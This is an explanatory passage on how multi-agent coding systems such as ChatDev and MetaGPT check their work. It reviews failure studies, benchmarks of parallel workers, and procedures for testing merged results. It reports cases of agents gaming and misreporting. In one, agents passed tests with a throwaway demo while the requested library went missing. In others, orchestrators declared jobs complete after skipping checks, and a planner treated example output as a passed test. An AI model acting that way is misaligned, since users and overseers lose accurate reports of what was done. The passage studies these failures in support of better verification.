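The surrounding software usually triggers handoff checks, but a team of agents can instead make checking one member's job, giving that agent a title such as "reviewer" or "tester" and a prompt that describes the role. Two research systems from 2023, ChatDev and MetaGPT, established this pattern. Each imitates a small software company. Agents playing managers, programmers and checkers turn a user's short request, such as one for a board game, into a program.

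### Who talks to whom in ChatDev

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into three phases (design, coding and testing) with five subtasks. Two agents handle each subtask. One gives instructions, the other proposes solutions, and they go back and forth until they agree.

| Subtask | Who talks | What they do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | Chief executive and chief technology officer | Decide what to build and how |
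| Code writing | Chief technology officer and programmer | Produce a first version |
| Code completion | Chief technology officer and programmer | Fill in functions that the first version left as placeholders |
| Code review | Reviewer and programmer | The reviewer reads the code without running it and asks for changes |
| System testing | Tester and programmer | The program runs, and the tester passes on any errors |

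ChatDev's reviewer and tester both have the user's request. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reprints ChatDev's prompts, and each one includes the request. But the reviewer's prompt describes someone who troubleshoots code, fixes bugs and suggests improvements. It has no instruction to go through the requirements one at a time and find the code that meets each.

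The stopping rule doesn't refer to the request either. A conversation ends when the code has come back unchanged twice, or after 10 rounds. Code can stop changing because it is right or because the reviewer has missed an error.

The topics of the review and testing discussions matched the assigned roles. The reviewer's most common complaint, in 34.85% of the review discussions, was that a function had no working code. Others concerned missing imports, unused classes and possible infinite loops. In testing, 45.76% of the errors were modules that Python couldn't find, and undefined names and failed imports made up another 15.25% each. These faults matter because a program that can't start meets no requirement, but finding them takes no knowledge of what the user wanted.

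### What review added in ChatDev's own measurements

Qian and colleagues stopped ChatDev after each stage and scored the programs it had produced so far. All the agents ran on GPT-3.5, a model from 2022–23, so the scores are weak evidence of how a current model would perform in the same roles.

| Stopped after | Completeness | Executability | Consistency | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
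| Code writing | 0.4100 | 0.7700 | 0.7958 | 0.2512 |
| Code completion | 0.6250 | 0.7400 | 0.7978 | 0.3690 |
| Code review | 0.5750 | 0.8100 | 0.7980 | 0.3717 |
| System testing | 0.5600 | 0.8800 | 0.8021 | 0.3953 |

Quality is the product of the other three columns. It rose by 0.144 in total, of which code completion contributed 0.118, testing 0.024 and review 0.003. Review made more programs run (0.74 to 0.81) but also left more with placeholders, and the two effects nearly cancel out. Qian and colleagues don't explain the loss of completeness. Perhaps the programmer sometimes answered a request for a new function by adding an empty one.

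The measures are crude, though, and they would hardly register a review that made a program do what the user had asked:

- *Completeness* is the share of programs without placeholder code. A feature that nobody started leaves no placeholder, so it costs nothing.
- *Executability* is the share that compile and run. It doesn't matter what they do when they run.
- *Consistency* compares the request with the code. A model converts each into a list of numbers that reflects its subject matter, and the score measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction.

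The broken workshop page would do well on all three, even if it gives Dana a false confirmation, because it contains no placeholders, it runs, and its code is clearly about sign-ups.

Consistency scores differ little between good and bad systems. GPT-Engineer, a single agent that Qian and colleagues used for comparison, scored 0.7887 although only 36% of its programs ran, while ChatDev scored 0.8021 with 88% running. The score rose only from 0.7978 to 0.7980 during review, but review may still have brought the programs closer to their requests, since the measure probably couldn't have detected such an improvement.

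Qian and colleagues found that removing every agent's role description lowered quality to 0.2212, the largest drop in their study. They report that prompting the reviewer to hunt carefully for bugs led to more specific criticism, while feedback stayed general without roles. But removing the role descriptions also removed the programmer's stated preference for graphical interfaces, so the drop doesn't measure what the reviewer contributed.

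### MetaGPT and executable feedback

*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) sets up five agent roles that exchange documents instead of chatting. The product manager turns the request into a requirements document. The architect uses it to write a design with file lists and interfaces, and the project manager hands out the tasks. Engineers write the code, and a quality engineer then writes test cases. Every document goes into a shared pool, where each agent picks up the kinds its role needs.

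The first versions of Hong and colleagues' system relied on models to review the code, and the reviews missed errors. They then added what they call executable feedback, in which the engineer agent writes and runs unit tests. If a test fails, the engineer checks the requirements document, the design and the existing code, fixes the code and tries again, up to three times.

This raised the share of tasks solved by 4.2 percentage points on HumanEval and 5.4 points on MBPP, another set of short programming problems. That is about 7 more problems out of 164 and 23 more out of 427. On larger programs, the average number of corrections people had to make fell from 2.25 to 0.83. The agents used about 27% more text.

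This is better evidence for running code than for having a tester. The engineer writes the tests that drive the repairs, so they have the usual weakness of tests that a worker writes for its own code. The reduction in manual corrections also concerns faults such as wrong class names and failed imports, each fixed by changing at most three lines. Hong and colleagues found that teams with more roles needed fewer corrections, but their comparison covered the engineer, product manager, architect and project manager, not the quality engineer.

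MetaGPT and ChatDev each performed better in the evaluation by its own developers. Hong and colleagues had people rate how well programs ran on a scale from 1 to 4, and MetaGPT averaged 3.75 against ChatDev's 2.25. Qian and colleagues found that 88% of ChatDev's programs ran, compared with 41% of MetaGPT's. The tasks and measures differed, so both results may be correct, but neither is a safe basis for choosing a team structure.

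### The Berkeley taxonomy of failures

Cemri, Pan and their colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, collected 1,642 records of runs by seven multi-agent systems on programming, mathematics and general tasks, and produced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). The seven systems included ChatDev and MetaGPT, neither of which they had built.

Six experts first read about 150 records, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, and noted what went wrong. Three annotators then labelled runs independently and revised the definitions until their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full collection. On a set that people had also labelled, it found 77% of the faults they had marked, and 83% of the faults it marked matched theirs.

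| Category | Fault | Share of all faults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System design (44.2%) | Breaking a requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| | Stepping outside the assigned role | 1.5% |
| | Repeating steps already finished | 15.7% |
| | Losing earlier parts of the conversation | 2.8% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.4%) | Restarting the conversation for no reason | 2.2% |
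| | Not asking about something unclear | 6.8% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Withholding information another agent needs | 0.85% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Stopping too early | 6.2% |
| | Checking incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |

The percentages add up to 100 even though one run can have several faults, so they are shares of faults, not of runs. They also depend on which runs were collected. Two hundred of them used CodeLlama-7b, a small model from 2023. In ChatDev, that model checked incorrectly in 69 of 100 runs, compared with 12 of 100 for the stronger Qwen2.5-Coder, although both played the same roles with the same job titles.

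The 23.5% leaves out some faults that a check against the original request should catch. Breaking a requirement and drifting away from the task are separate entries, and the checkers in these systems miss many such faults. For example, when a user asked ChatDev for a version of Wordle with a new five-letter word each day, the program drew its words from a fixed list. It did so again when the prompt explicitly ruled out a fixed word bank.

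ChatDev produced a chess program that compiled and went through the review phases, but it failed while running and didn't enforce the rules of chess. People who ask for a chess game don't explain the rules, so a reviewer looking for bugs would have had to supply them itself. Cemri and colleagues found that many checkers only looked at whether the code compiled or still contained "to do" comments, even when their prompts asked for thorough checks.

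MetaGPT's attempt at chess shows how tests can miss what the code leaves out. The code had movement rules for pawns, but only a comment where the rules for other pieces should go. The tests made one move each with a knight, a bishop, a rook, a queen and a king, and expected the program to accept each one. A program that accepts every move would pass them all. To find the fault, the tester needed to try at least one illegal move, such as moving a rook diagonally.

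Some of the recorded checks never took place. HyperAgent, a system for fixing software bugs, has a planner that directs other agents. While HyperAgent was working on a plotting library, the agent that runs code presented some output and said it was "just an example". The planner thanked the agent for running the test and continued as though the test had passed.

In the mathematics runs, rereading the question was often enough to check an answer. One problem listed eight quiz scores, mentioned a forgotten ninth, and gave an average of 70. The agents divided by ten instead of nine and answered that the missing score was 130, when it was 60. In another run, they correctly worked out that John had spent $4,500 on animals, the amount the question asked for, but then calculated how much he had left and answered $5,500. Their arithmetic was correct, so checking it would not have revealed the error.

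### Checking faults in runs that succeeded

Cemri and colleagues also compared successful and failed runs, without telling the model that labelled them which was which.

| | Checked incompletely or not at all | Checked incorrectly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatDev, successful runs | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| ChatDev, failed runs | 10.0% | 25.0% |
| MetaGPT, successful runs | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| MetaGPT, failed runs | 5.6% | 27.8% |

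Agents lost track of when to stop only in failed runs, but Cemri and colleagues conclude that verification faults are often not fatal. This makes sense, because a careless check does no harm if the program is already right. A team therefore can't judge its reviewer by the team's successes, since a reviewer that approves everything will look competent whenever the programmer has done well.

The percentages are consistent with about 10 successful runs for ChatDev and 12 for MetaGPT, so each figure for successful runs represents one or two cases. That is enough to show that checking faults occur in successful runs, but not to estimate how often.

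Some evidence suggests that dedicated checking roles help. With GPT-4o and the same programming tasks, MetaGPT had 60–68% fewer design and misalignment faults than ChatDev but 1.56 times as many verification faults. Cemri and colleagues attribute the difference in verification to ChatDev's separate review and testing phases. The pattern was similar with the open-weight Qwen model, where MetaGPT stopped too early in 47 of 100 runs and ChatDev in 1. However, the two systems differ in many other ways, and MetaGPT generally did better overall.

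### What happened when researchers strengthened the reviewer

Cemri and colleagues then tried to fix ChatDev in two ways. In one, they rewrote the role prompts so that only the senior agent in a conversation could end it. Previously, the chief product officer had sometimes ended a discussion with the chief executive before they had covered all the user's constraints. The new prompts also told the tester to look for edge cases specific to the task, not just superficial ones.

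ChatDev normally moves through its phases once, but the other version could loop back. The process ended only when the chief technology officer confirmed that the programmer had satisfied all the reviews, or when it reached a maximum number of rounds.

They tested both on 32 requests for small programs, from a two-player chess game to a body-mass calculator, and on HumanEval.

| Version of ChatDev | Small programs solved | HumanEval |
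| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 25.0% (8 of 32) | 89.6% |
| Better prompts | 34.4% (11 of 32) | 90.3% |
| Review loop | 40.6% (13 of 32) | 91.5% |

The review loop's 15.6-point gain is a difference of five programs out of 32. For two independent samples, the standard error of the difference between success rates is √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂), which here is √(0.25 × 0.75/32 + 0.406 × 0.594/32), or about 12 points. The gain is only 1.3 times the standard error, and its 95% interval runs from about −7 to +38 points.

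That calculation ignores that both versions attempted the same 32 requests, and accounting for this could make the comparison more precise. But even in the best case, where the loop solved five additional programs and lost none, a two-sided sign test shows that if neither version were better, a result at least that lopsided would have a probability of 2 × 0.5⁵, or about 6%. The loop's improvement may well be real, but this experiment is too small to establish it, and the better prompts gained only three programs.

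The review loop's 1.9-point gain on HumanEval equals about three of the 164 problems. ChatDev already solved nine in ten of the 164, so it had little room to improve. Each problem also precisely describes a single function, which leaves less for a reviewer to work out than a request like "write me a chess game" does.

Cemri and colleagues describe two different checks as the source of the 15.6-point gain. In the main text, it is an added step that checks the high-level objective of the task. In the detailed appendix, it is the loop with its rule about satisfied reviews. If ChatDev had built the workshop sign-up page, the reviewer might have complained only about a slow database query and a badly named function. Once the programmer had fixed both, the chief technology officer could truthfully confirm that the reviews were satisfied, and the page would still have no download button. The loop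 ensures that somebody acts on the reviewer's objections, but it doesn't catch problems the reviewer never raised.

It is therefore hard to say what the experiment tested. The loop also gave the programmer more attempts, which could have solved a few more programs even if the reviewer's judgement was no better. Nineteen of the 32 programs still failed, although many solutions to exercises of this sort exist online. Cemri and colleagues say that neither change was a substantial improvement, and recommend checks at several levels, from whether the code is correct to whether it meets the user's objective.

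### A verifier in a mathematics team

In the same study, Cemri and colleagues tested a dedicated verifier outside software development, using AG2, a toolkit for building teams of agents. The original team paired a student agent with an assistant agent that could run Python. They compared it with the same pair using a better prompt that included a section on verifying the answer, and with a team made up of a problem solver, a coder and a verifier. Only the verifier could end the conversation. Each team worked through 200 school mathematics problems six times.

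| Team | With GPT-4 | With GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original pair | 84.75% | 84.25% |
| Same pair, better prompt | 89.75% | 89.00% |
| Solver, coder and verifier | 85.50% | 88.83% |

With GPT-4, the verifier added less than a point, and the difference from the original pair wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.4). With GPT-4o, both changes gave a significant gain, but the separate verifier did no better than the prompt that asked the existing agents to check their work.

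I wouldn't credit verification with all of that gain, either.

 

Both new versions also included a rule to answer "None" when a problem was missing information. In one published conversation using the original prompt, which had no such rule, the assistant correctly explained that a question about ribbon couldn't be solved, but its partner kept telling it to continue. Some of the improvement may come from giving the agents a way to say that a problem has no answer.

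In the published example of the three-agent team, the verifier does very little. The solver works out that Sara must mow the lawn 17 times to earn the last $170 for a jacket and shoes. The verifier calls on the coder, whose program also gives 17, and then declares the problem solved. But the program rounds down when it divides, so if Sara had needed $175, it would still have answered 17, leaving her $5 short. The verifier didn't mention this flaw, which didn't affect the answer because $170 divides evenly by $10. The comparison of ChatDev and MetaGPT runs also found flawed checks in successful runs.

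### Reviewer roles in 2026 products

Many coding agents now create workers as they go, and simulated chief executives haven't become standard, but the reviewer role is still in use. OpenClaw, software for running AI agents, added a reviewer in September 2026. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw v2026.9.5* (2026) describes a Reviewer that receives the request, the source material and a draft, and points out where they conflict, with evidence. In its example, the draft gives the wrong deadline for returning a purchase. Users can add the Reviewer on its own or as part of a team with a chief of staff, a researcher and a writer.

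The design corrects a weakness of ChatDev's reviewer by making it the Reviewer's job to compare the draft with the instructions. The main agent still has to pass on all the necessary material. If it passes on a summary of the request, the Reviewer will check the draft against that summary instead of the original request. The Reviewer may also run on the same model as the writer. According to ClawBeat, the Reviewer's advantage is that checking is its only task, but there are no measurements to support this.

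Anthropic's reviewer for scientific work compares Claude's statements with the record of what ran. It now starts automatically after responses and at intervals during long jobs, and it is on by default for subscribers to the more expensive plans. Anthropic says it reads Claude's recent responses, the approved plan, the saved files and the execution record. That list doesn't include the user's original request, so this reviewer, too, could miss a requirement left out of the plan.

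Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* introduces a service that sends a team of agents to examine every proposed change. The company's code output per engineer had grown by 200% in a year, and many changes were getting only a quick skim. The service is meant to catch the bugs that a skim would miss. It works much like ChatDev's reviewer, but with several far stronger models at once. Like that reviewer, it may overlook missing features, because a missing feature isn't a bug in any line of the change.

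*Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's blog post, describes several further layers in the Claude Code team's own process, including a subagent that reads each change in a fresh context window before the main review and a separate security review whose open findings block the change. paddo considers it a good process but objects that every reviewer in it is Claude. In paddo's logs, a different model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29. These are one developer's records, and another pass by Claude might have found some of the same bugs.

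## Testing the merged result as a whole

Dana's false confirmation appears only when the parts run together, so someone has to assemble the page and use it. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Account for every subtask. The orchestrator collects the finished parts. For each unfinished one, it waits until a fixed time and then gives the work to another agent or does it itself.
2. Merge the parts in one place and confirm that each has arrived. A merge tool reports a conflict when two agents have changed the same lines, but work can also disappear without one. *CooperBench* (2026), a benchmark for pairs of coding agents, records a merge with no conflicts that lost one agent's new functions, so the code that needed them stopped with an error.
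3. Freeze the product, so that no agent changes it during the checks. In a Codex run that Li and colleagues examined, the orchestrator had already built its program when a worker replaced the main file and the build settings. Any earlier test result would have described a program that no longer existed.
4. Build it from clean, in a fresh folder with an empty database and only the files that the user will receive. Workers leave things behind. A forgotten test entry from the database worker would take one of the 40 places.
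5. Run the checks from the user's side, through the page, command or file that the user will actually open.
6. Repair what failed.
7. Go back to step 3 after every change, however small, and run all the checks again.

### One test for the sign-up page

The test simulates sign-up attempts by 41 people. Ali signs up first and immediately tries again, 39 others follow, and Dana comes last. Ali's second attempt comes early because once the page is full, a refusal might be due to the limit of 40 and wouldn't show whether the page rejects duplicates. At the end, the test requests the list as the organiser.

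| What the test does | A sound page | The page as merged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ali signs up | 1 entry, 1 confirmation | 1 entry, 1 confirmation |
| Ali signs up again | 1 entry, 1 confirmation | 1 entry, 2 confirmations |
| 39 others sign up | 40 entries, 40 confirmations | 40 entries, 41 confirmations |
| Dana signs up | 40 entries, 40 confirmations | 40 entries, 42 confirmations |
| The organiser downloads the list | A file with 40 names | No download button |

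The database holds the right 40 people, but two extra messages went out, one to Ali and one to Dana. The test should compare addresses as well as totals, because a missing message and an extra one would cancel out in the total.

The test also reveals that the button is missing, but only because it requests the list the way the organiser would. A test that reads the names straight from the database is easier to write but would not reveal the missing button.

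Suppose the orchestrator changes the email step to send a confirmation only if the address is in the database. Dana no longer gets one, so a test of Dana's case alone would pass. Rerunning the whole test shows that Ali still gets two, because Ali's address is in the database. To fix both cases, the database code can report when it saves a new entry, and the email code can send a confirmation only after that report. The download needs a new brief and a new merge, and then the same test runs again on a clean build.

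### Testing a stand-in

Agents often check something more convenient than what the user will do. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, gave 12 models 61 programming tasks in which a user's requests arrived in stages, and examined every failed run. In 75.3% of these, the agent had skipped a relevant check along the user's path or had tested a stand-in, such as a helper function. A new internal routine can pass its own test while the live service still uses the old one. These agents worked alone, so merging wasn't the cause. An orchestrator has even more pieces that are convenient to test, because every worker returns one.

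In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) saw similar behaviour when agents had to rebuild a program and could compare their version with a working copy. They read 17 runs by a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent on seven hard tasks. In every run, the agent stopped right after one of its checks passed, although many hidden tests still failed. On one task, which was to rebuild a database tool, the agent's tests never connected to a database.

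A test can pass on something other than the delivered product. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes agents that were asked to write a library and had access to the tests. They passed the tests with a throwaway demo and left the library unused or missing. A check on a library therefore has to import the delivered files, as a user's program would, and a check on a website has to open the address that visitors will use.

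Tests of the merged result have to cover everything the user sees. In one Kimi Code run, four workers translated parts of a package into another programming language. After merging their work, the orchestrator compared the normal output and exit codes with the original's, but not the error messages, which it knew it had simplified. It then declared the job complete.

### When each half works alone

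Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, measured how well two agents' changes to the same project work together. They built 155 pairs of requests, each with a solution that satisfies both requests. Each agent normally sees only its own request.

In the 85 pairs that Mediratta and colleagues call contradictory, both agents need to change the same code. One request might ask for a sort to ignore capitalization and the other for an option to sort in descending order, so each agent rewrites the same line. In the 70 complementary pairs, the two changes have to share an interface, and they fail if, say, a lookup function returns a list while the code that calls it expects a dictionary.

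Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 85 of the 155 pairs under several arrangements. The table gives the share of pairs in which the final code met both requests.

| Arrangement | Contradictory pairs | Complementary pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents in turn, the second starting from the first one's code | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |

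Six combinations of open-weight models and agent software showed the same drop on average, from 60% to 19% on contradictory pairs and from 72% to 53% on complementary ones.

Mediratta and colleagues read the failed Opus runs. In 58% of the contradictory failures with parallel agents, each half passed its own tests but no combination of the two passed the joint tests. The researchers tried applying both sets of edits, merging them with Git (the standard tool for combining code changes), and giving the conflicts to a model, and counted a pair as solved if any of the three worked. Git reported a conflict in 98% of these failures, so an orchestrator would at least have had a warning.

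In 53% of the failures among complementary pairs, the code merged successfully, but the two halves didn't match on a name, a function's inputs or the structure of the data. The sign-up page failed this way. An orchestrator finds such faults by running the merged code.

Giving each agent better tests doesn't remove the problem. When each agent could debug against the final tests for its own request, 38% of the contradictory pairs succeeded. A single agent with both requests and all the tests succeeded on 98%. Letting the parallel agents message each other helped little, partly because they left about a third of the messages unread.

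Mediratta and colleagues chose the pairs because their requests interact, and no orchestrator had divided the work. The percentages therefore measure how agents cope with such a clash, not how often one occurs. In an example from *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026), one worker adds a cache that remembers prices, and another adds a function that updates many prices directly in the database. Both changes are correct alone, but after the merge a customer can see a price of 100 when the database has 80.

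When Xia and colleagues built tasks like this around real functions from Django, a framework for building websites, the changes interfered in 105 of 108 runs. When they paired real changes that Django's maintainers had already accepted, they found interference in 1 of 834 runs. Neither figure gives the rate for new parallel work, because the first comes from deliberately built tasks and reviewers had probably resolved most clashes before accepting the changes used for the second.

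The first count of interference among the accepted changes was misleadingly high. Each change was tested alone on only its own tests, but the merged code was tested on both changes' tests, so a change that broke the other's tests by itself looked like a clash between the two. Running the full set of tests every time removed nearly all the apparent interference.

An orchestrator can use the same method to decide who should make a repair. If a test fails with one worker's change alone, the orchestrator sends the change back to that worker. If the test fails only when the changes are combined, the fault is in how they interact, and sending the repair to either worker with the old brief won't help. This method works best for changes to an existing program, because pieces of a new one may not run alone.

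### Parallel workers in Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code

Li and colleagues tested whether parallel workers improve the finished product. They gave three coding agents the same 354 tasks twice, once with workers available and once without. The 2,124 runs cost about $20,800 in usage. The tasks were 254 long jobs, such as rebuilding a whole program, and 100 bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified. Codex ran on GPT-5.4, Claude Code on Claude Opus 5 and Kimi Code on Kimi K3. Time limits were the same in both modes.

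The published percentages for each benchmark imply these totals:

| Agent | Tasks fully solved without workers | With workers | Change in percentage points | Tokens used, relative to no workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | 146 | 154 | +2.3 | 3.31 times |
| Kimi Code | 155 | 136 | −5.4 | 2.36 times |
| Claude Code | 164 | 122 | −11.9 | 1.41 times |

The losses are statistically significant, but Codex's gain isn't. Mean running time also rose with workers in 14 of the 15 combinations of agent and benchmark.

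The averages combine short and long jobs, which had different results. Claude Code fell from 83 bug fixes solved to 59, but on LoopsBench, the benchmark with the longest jobs, it rose from 2 tasks to 6 out of 28. Codex solved one more LoopsBench task and Kimi Code solved no more than before, but all three passed a larger share of the tests there.

Lyu and colleagues later ran Codex with newer models on randomly drawn whole-program tasks and found a similarly small benefit. Workers raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. On hard tasks, workers added 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol. A single agent gained 6.7 points, at about 50% more cost, when one added sentence told it to probe the original program thoroughly before writing and to check every recorded behaviour at the end. Much of the workers' benefit apparently came from checks that the single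 agent had skipped. With GPT-6.1 Sol, which works longer before it stops, workers added only 2.8 points.

Li and colleagues also read all 1,062 runs with workers and compared each with the corresponding run without workers. They found 804 instances of coordination faults across 650 runs. Two annotators labelled each run independently, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77. The table shows the faults most relevant to a final check.

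| Fault | Instances |
| --- | --- |
| Delegation used up the time or resources needed for critical work | 154 |
| Workers stopped before they had finished | 128 |
| One agent overwrote another's deliverable | 120 |
| Nobody took over work that had failed | 42 |
| The orchestrator declared completion without fully checking the whole | 18 |
| A worker assigned to check never returned its verdict | 17 |
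| Part of the job had no owner | 16 |
| The orchestrator merged more work after the checks | 7 |

The last four rows add up to 58, or about 7% of all instances. Final checks still matter, because many runs lost time or files earlier on, and a run that is cut off halfway can't wrongly declare completion. Some faults were also harmless. In one Claude Code run, nobody replaced a checking worker that had crashed, and the product still passed 147 of 148 tests.

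A Kimi Code run shows how the time runs out. The task was to rebuild seqtk, a command-line tool for processing biological sequences, in 40 minutes. The orchestrator sensibly began with the shared code: a reader for the data files, a dispatcher that sends each command to the right function, and a build script. After 17.5 minutes it gave 22 commands to 20 workers at once and waited for the whole batch, assuming that workers could run for two hours.

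Two workers reported back, at 22.3 and 26.7 minutes, but the orchestrator did nothing with their results because the other 18 were still running. The run ended at 40 minutes. The submitted program built successfully but passed 92 of 440 tests, and several commands were missing, including the basic one for transforming sequences. The division of work was reasonable, but the orchestrator never reached the integration and final tests it had planned.

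Parallel checking did help in other runs. While Codex was writing a set of security exercises, one worker found that an attack on a digital signature scheme had to account for a property of the curve the scheme used. The orchestrator corrected its method and the product passed every check, whereas the run without workers failed. In another task, a worker probed the original package and discovered the correct naming rules for column headings, which the agent working alone had got wrong. Both findings came early enough to be used. Li and colleagues picked these cases from 131 pairs of runs in which the version with workers had done better or finished much faster, so they show how independent checking can help but not how often it does.

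### Systems that run but are incomplete

Given enough time, teams of agents usually deliver something that works to some extent. In *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen*, Ren, Bai and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents, four by default, build ten web applications from scratch, including a messaging app, an online shop and a live classroom. They organised the teams in ten ways. The requirements came from university software engineering courses. After each of up to three rounds, an automated grader used the deployed application through a browser and its programming interface, inspected the code, and sent back a list of unmet requirements.

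Of 1,440 unmet requirements, 86% still earned partial credit. Missing features and incomplete logic accounted for 56% of the total. In a typical case, deleting an account logged the user out but left the user's messages in place. A check that opens the application and tries the main functions would pass most of these systems, just as the orchestrator passed the sign-up page after a single trial.

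One fault can also hide many others. If login breaks, nobody can test anything that requires an account. In one run, a single broken step blocked 14 later checks, and 39% of runs had at least one such failure. The untested features may be correct, since a different agent often wrote them. It makes sense to repair the earliest broken step and rerun everything before sending any later part back to its worker.

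The grader's lists were useful. Scores rose in 82% of the steps from one round to the next, and 94.7% of runs ended above their first score. But the grader had a detailed list of weighted requirements for each project, and a checking stage that writes its own list from the request will find less.

Ren and colleagues' comparison of team structures is also relevant to the sign-up page failure. Some teams divided the work by technical layer, with two agents on the visible pages and two on the server behind them. Others gave each agent a whole feature, from the page down to the stored data. Feature teams averaged 82.5 points out of 100 across the projects, and layer teams averaged 76.9. Feature teams led by 25 points on a system for managing company assets, where one action has to update the stored data, respect permissions and write to a log. Layer teams did best of all ten arrangements on a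 permissions platform, where the boundary between the two sides was clear.

The orchestrator split the sign-up page by layer. If it had split the page by feature, it might have given one worker everything involved in getting a place (R1 to R4) and another the organiser's list. A single brief would then have covered Dana's case, and a worker would have been responsible for R5.

### Checking again after every change

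A tester who rechecks only the reported fault after a repair would miss any faults the repair introduced and any others that remain. In Feng and colleagues' tasks, 11.4% of requirements that had once passed failed a later check. In 20.9% of cases where an agent successfully repaired one requirement, another stated requirement was still unmet. Only 15.4% of failed stages became fully correct within the two repair attempts allowed.

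One of Ren and colleagues' messaging apps scored 80.9 after its second round. In the third, the agents fixed profile editing and some documentation but broke user search, friend requests, message sending and unread counts, and the score fell to 66.0. An orchestrator should therefore save every frozen version with its test results, and deliver the best one if time runs out during a repair.

Repeating the old tests isn't enough, either. Lyu and colleagues traced 15 edits that broke shared code in long runs with workers, usually by adding an error check that also rejected valid input. In 14, the agent had run its own test cases after the edit, but none used an input that the edited code now rejected. While rebuilding a compiler, for example, an orchestrator added a rule that rejected any string followed by a line break, which every import line contains. It then ran 27 checks, all on one-line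 programs.

After a repair, the checking stage needs all the old inputs plus some new ones that pass through the changed code. On the sign-up page, once the email step depends on the database's reply, the new inputs could include Ali's address in capital letters, or two people trying to take the last place. Property tests can generate some of these inputs.

### Reserving time and giving the merge an owner

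The orchestrator has to reserve time for merging, checking and repair before it delegates. Let *m* be the time to merge, *c* the time for one clean build with all the checks, *f* the time for one repair, and *r* the number of repairs it allows. The reserve is then *m* + (*r* + 1)*c* + *rf*, because every repair needs another full check. If merging takes 4 minutes and each check and each repair takes 3, allowing two repairs requires 4 + 9 + 6 = 19 minutes.

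In the 40-minute seqtk run, that would have meant collecting results at minute 21, before the fastest worker had finished. Allowing one repair shortens the reserve to 13 minutes and moves the deadline to minute 27, when two workers had reported. With these made-up but modest durations, the orchestrator had delegated too late or too much at once under either deadline, and it could have known this before it started the workers.

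Li and colleagues' timing data fit this reasoning. In runs with workers, the last worker typically finished 83% of the way through the run for Codex, 94% for Kimi Code and 100% for Claude Code. Codex, which had the most time left after its workers finished, was the only agent that solved more tasks with workers than without them, and Claude Code had the largest drop. The three products differ in many other ways, including their models, so three data points can't establish the cause.

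Merging each part as it arrives reduces the risk. In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026), a manager agent first gets the project running, with placeholders where necessary. Each worker then changes its own copy, and the manager merges finished work into one main version, which is available if time runs out. The main version still needs a clean build at the end. Lyu and colleagues told agents in long runs to keep the program building after every change, but 2 of 30 runs with workers ended with a program that didn't build, compared with none of the 38 runs without workers.

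The orchestrator is the natural owner of the merged product, since no worker has seen all the parts. Chacón Sartori's merging experiment suggests that the orchestrator needs the complete written requirements. A separate agent just for merging is not clearly an improvement, and Cursor, which makes a coding tool, removed the one in its own system.

Conflicts can have a different owner. In the manager's system, the worker whose change causes a conflict must resolve it. That worker has the context for its own change, though it also needs to see the other side of the conflict. Without such a rule, each agent may expect the other to do the merging, which happened in some of Mediratta and colleagues' runs. When they showed both agents the two requests, the agents usually agreed on an owner for the contested code. Runs with an agreed owner succeeded 61% of the time, against 29% for runs without one,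 though the second group probably contains fewer than ten runs.

If two subtasks have to change the same code, running them one after the other is safer. On the contradictory pairs, doing so raised Opus 4.8's success rate from 16% to 54% for about the same number of tokens. Having a model reconcile the finished halves raised it only from 14% to 16%.

Each interface between parts also needs an owner. In an extra experiment by Lyu and colleagues, Codex rebuilt the interpreter for the Lua programming language. The orchestrator wrote the core and gave each of the nine standard libraries to a worker. Two of the libraries needed access to the core's record of which functions were currently running, but no agent had the job of providing it. That gap accounts for 69 of the 76 tests that the team failed and an agent working alone passed. On the sign-up page, the meaning of "signs up" is a similar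 interface, and the database worker should own it.

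## Re-reading the original request before declaring completion

After the last repair, the orchestrator has to decide whether to tell the user that the job is done. By then it may have been working for hours, and the user's message may be the oldest text in its context window or may no longer be there.

### Why closed subtasks look like a finished job

When the context window fills up, the software replaces earlier text with a summary (compaction). The summary focuses on the work in progress, so it can easily leave out a requirement that nobody is working on. "A sign-up page with a form, a 40-place limit and confirmation emails" is a fair summary of the workshop request, but it leaves out R5.

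The plan then replaces the request as the measure of completion. Once every subtask is marked done, the plan shows no remaining work, and no worker has seen enough of the request to notice what is missing. "All subtasks closed" is then true even though R5 never became a subtask.

Very long jobs run over many sessions, each of which starts with an empty context window. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes Claude's attempts to build a copy of the claude.ai website this way. Once some features existed, Claude would see in a later session that progress had been made and declare the job done. It is hard to tell from working code what is missing.

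An agent can also mistake the end of a stage for the end of the job. In a run from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), Qwen3.7-Max wrote a hypothesis, then reported that it had completed the first stage and was ready for its next instruction. It stopped after about 65 seconds without running an experiment.

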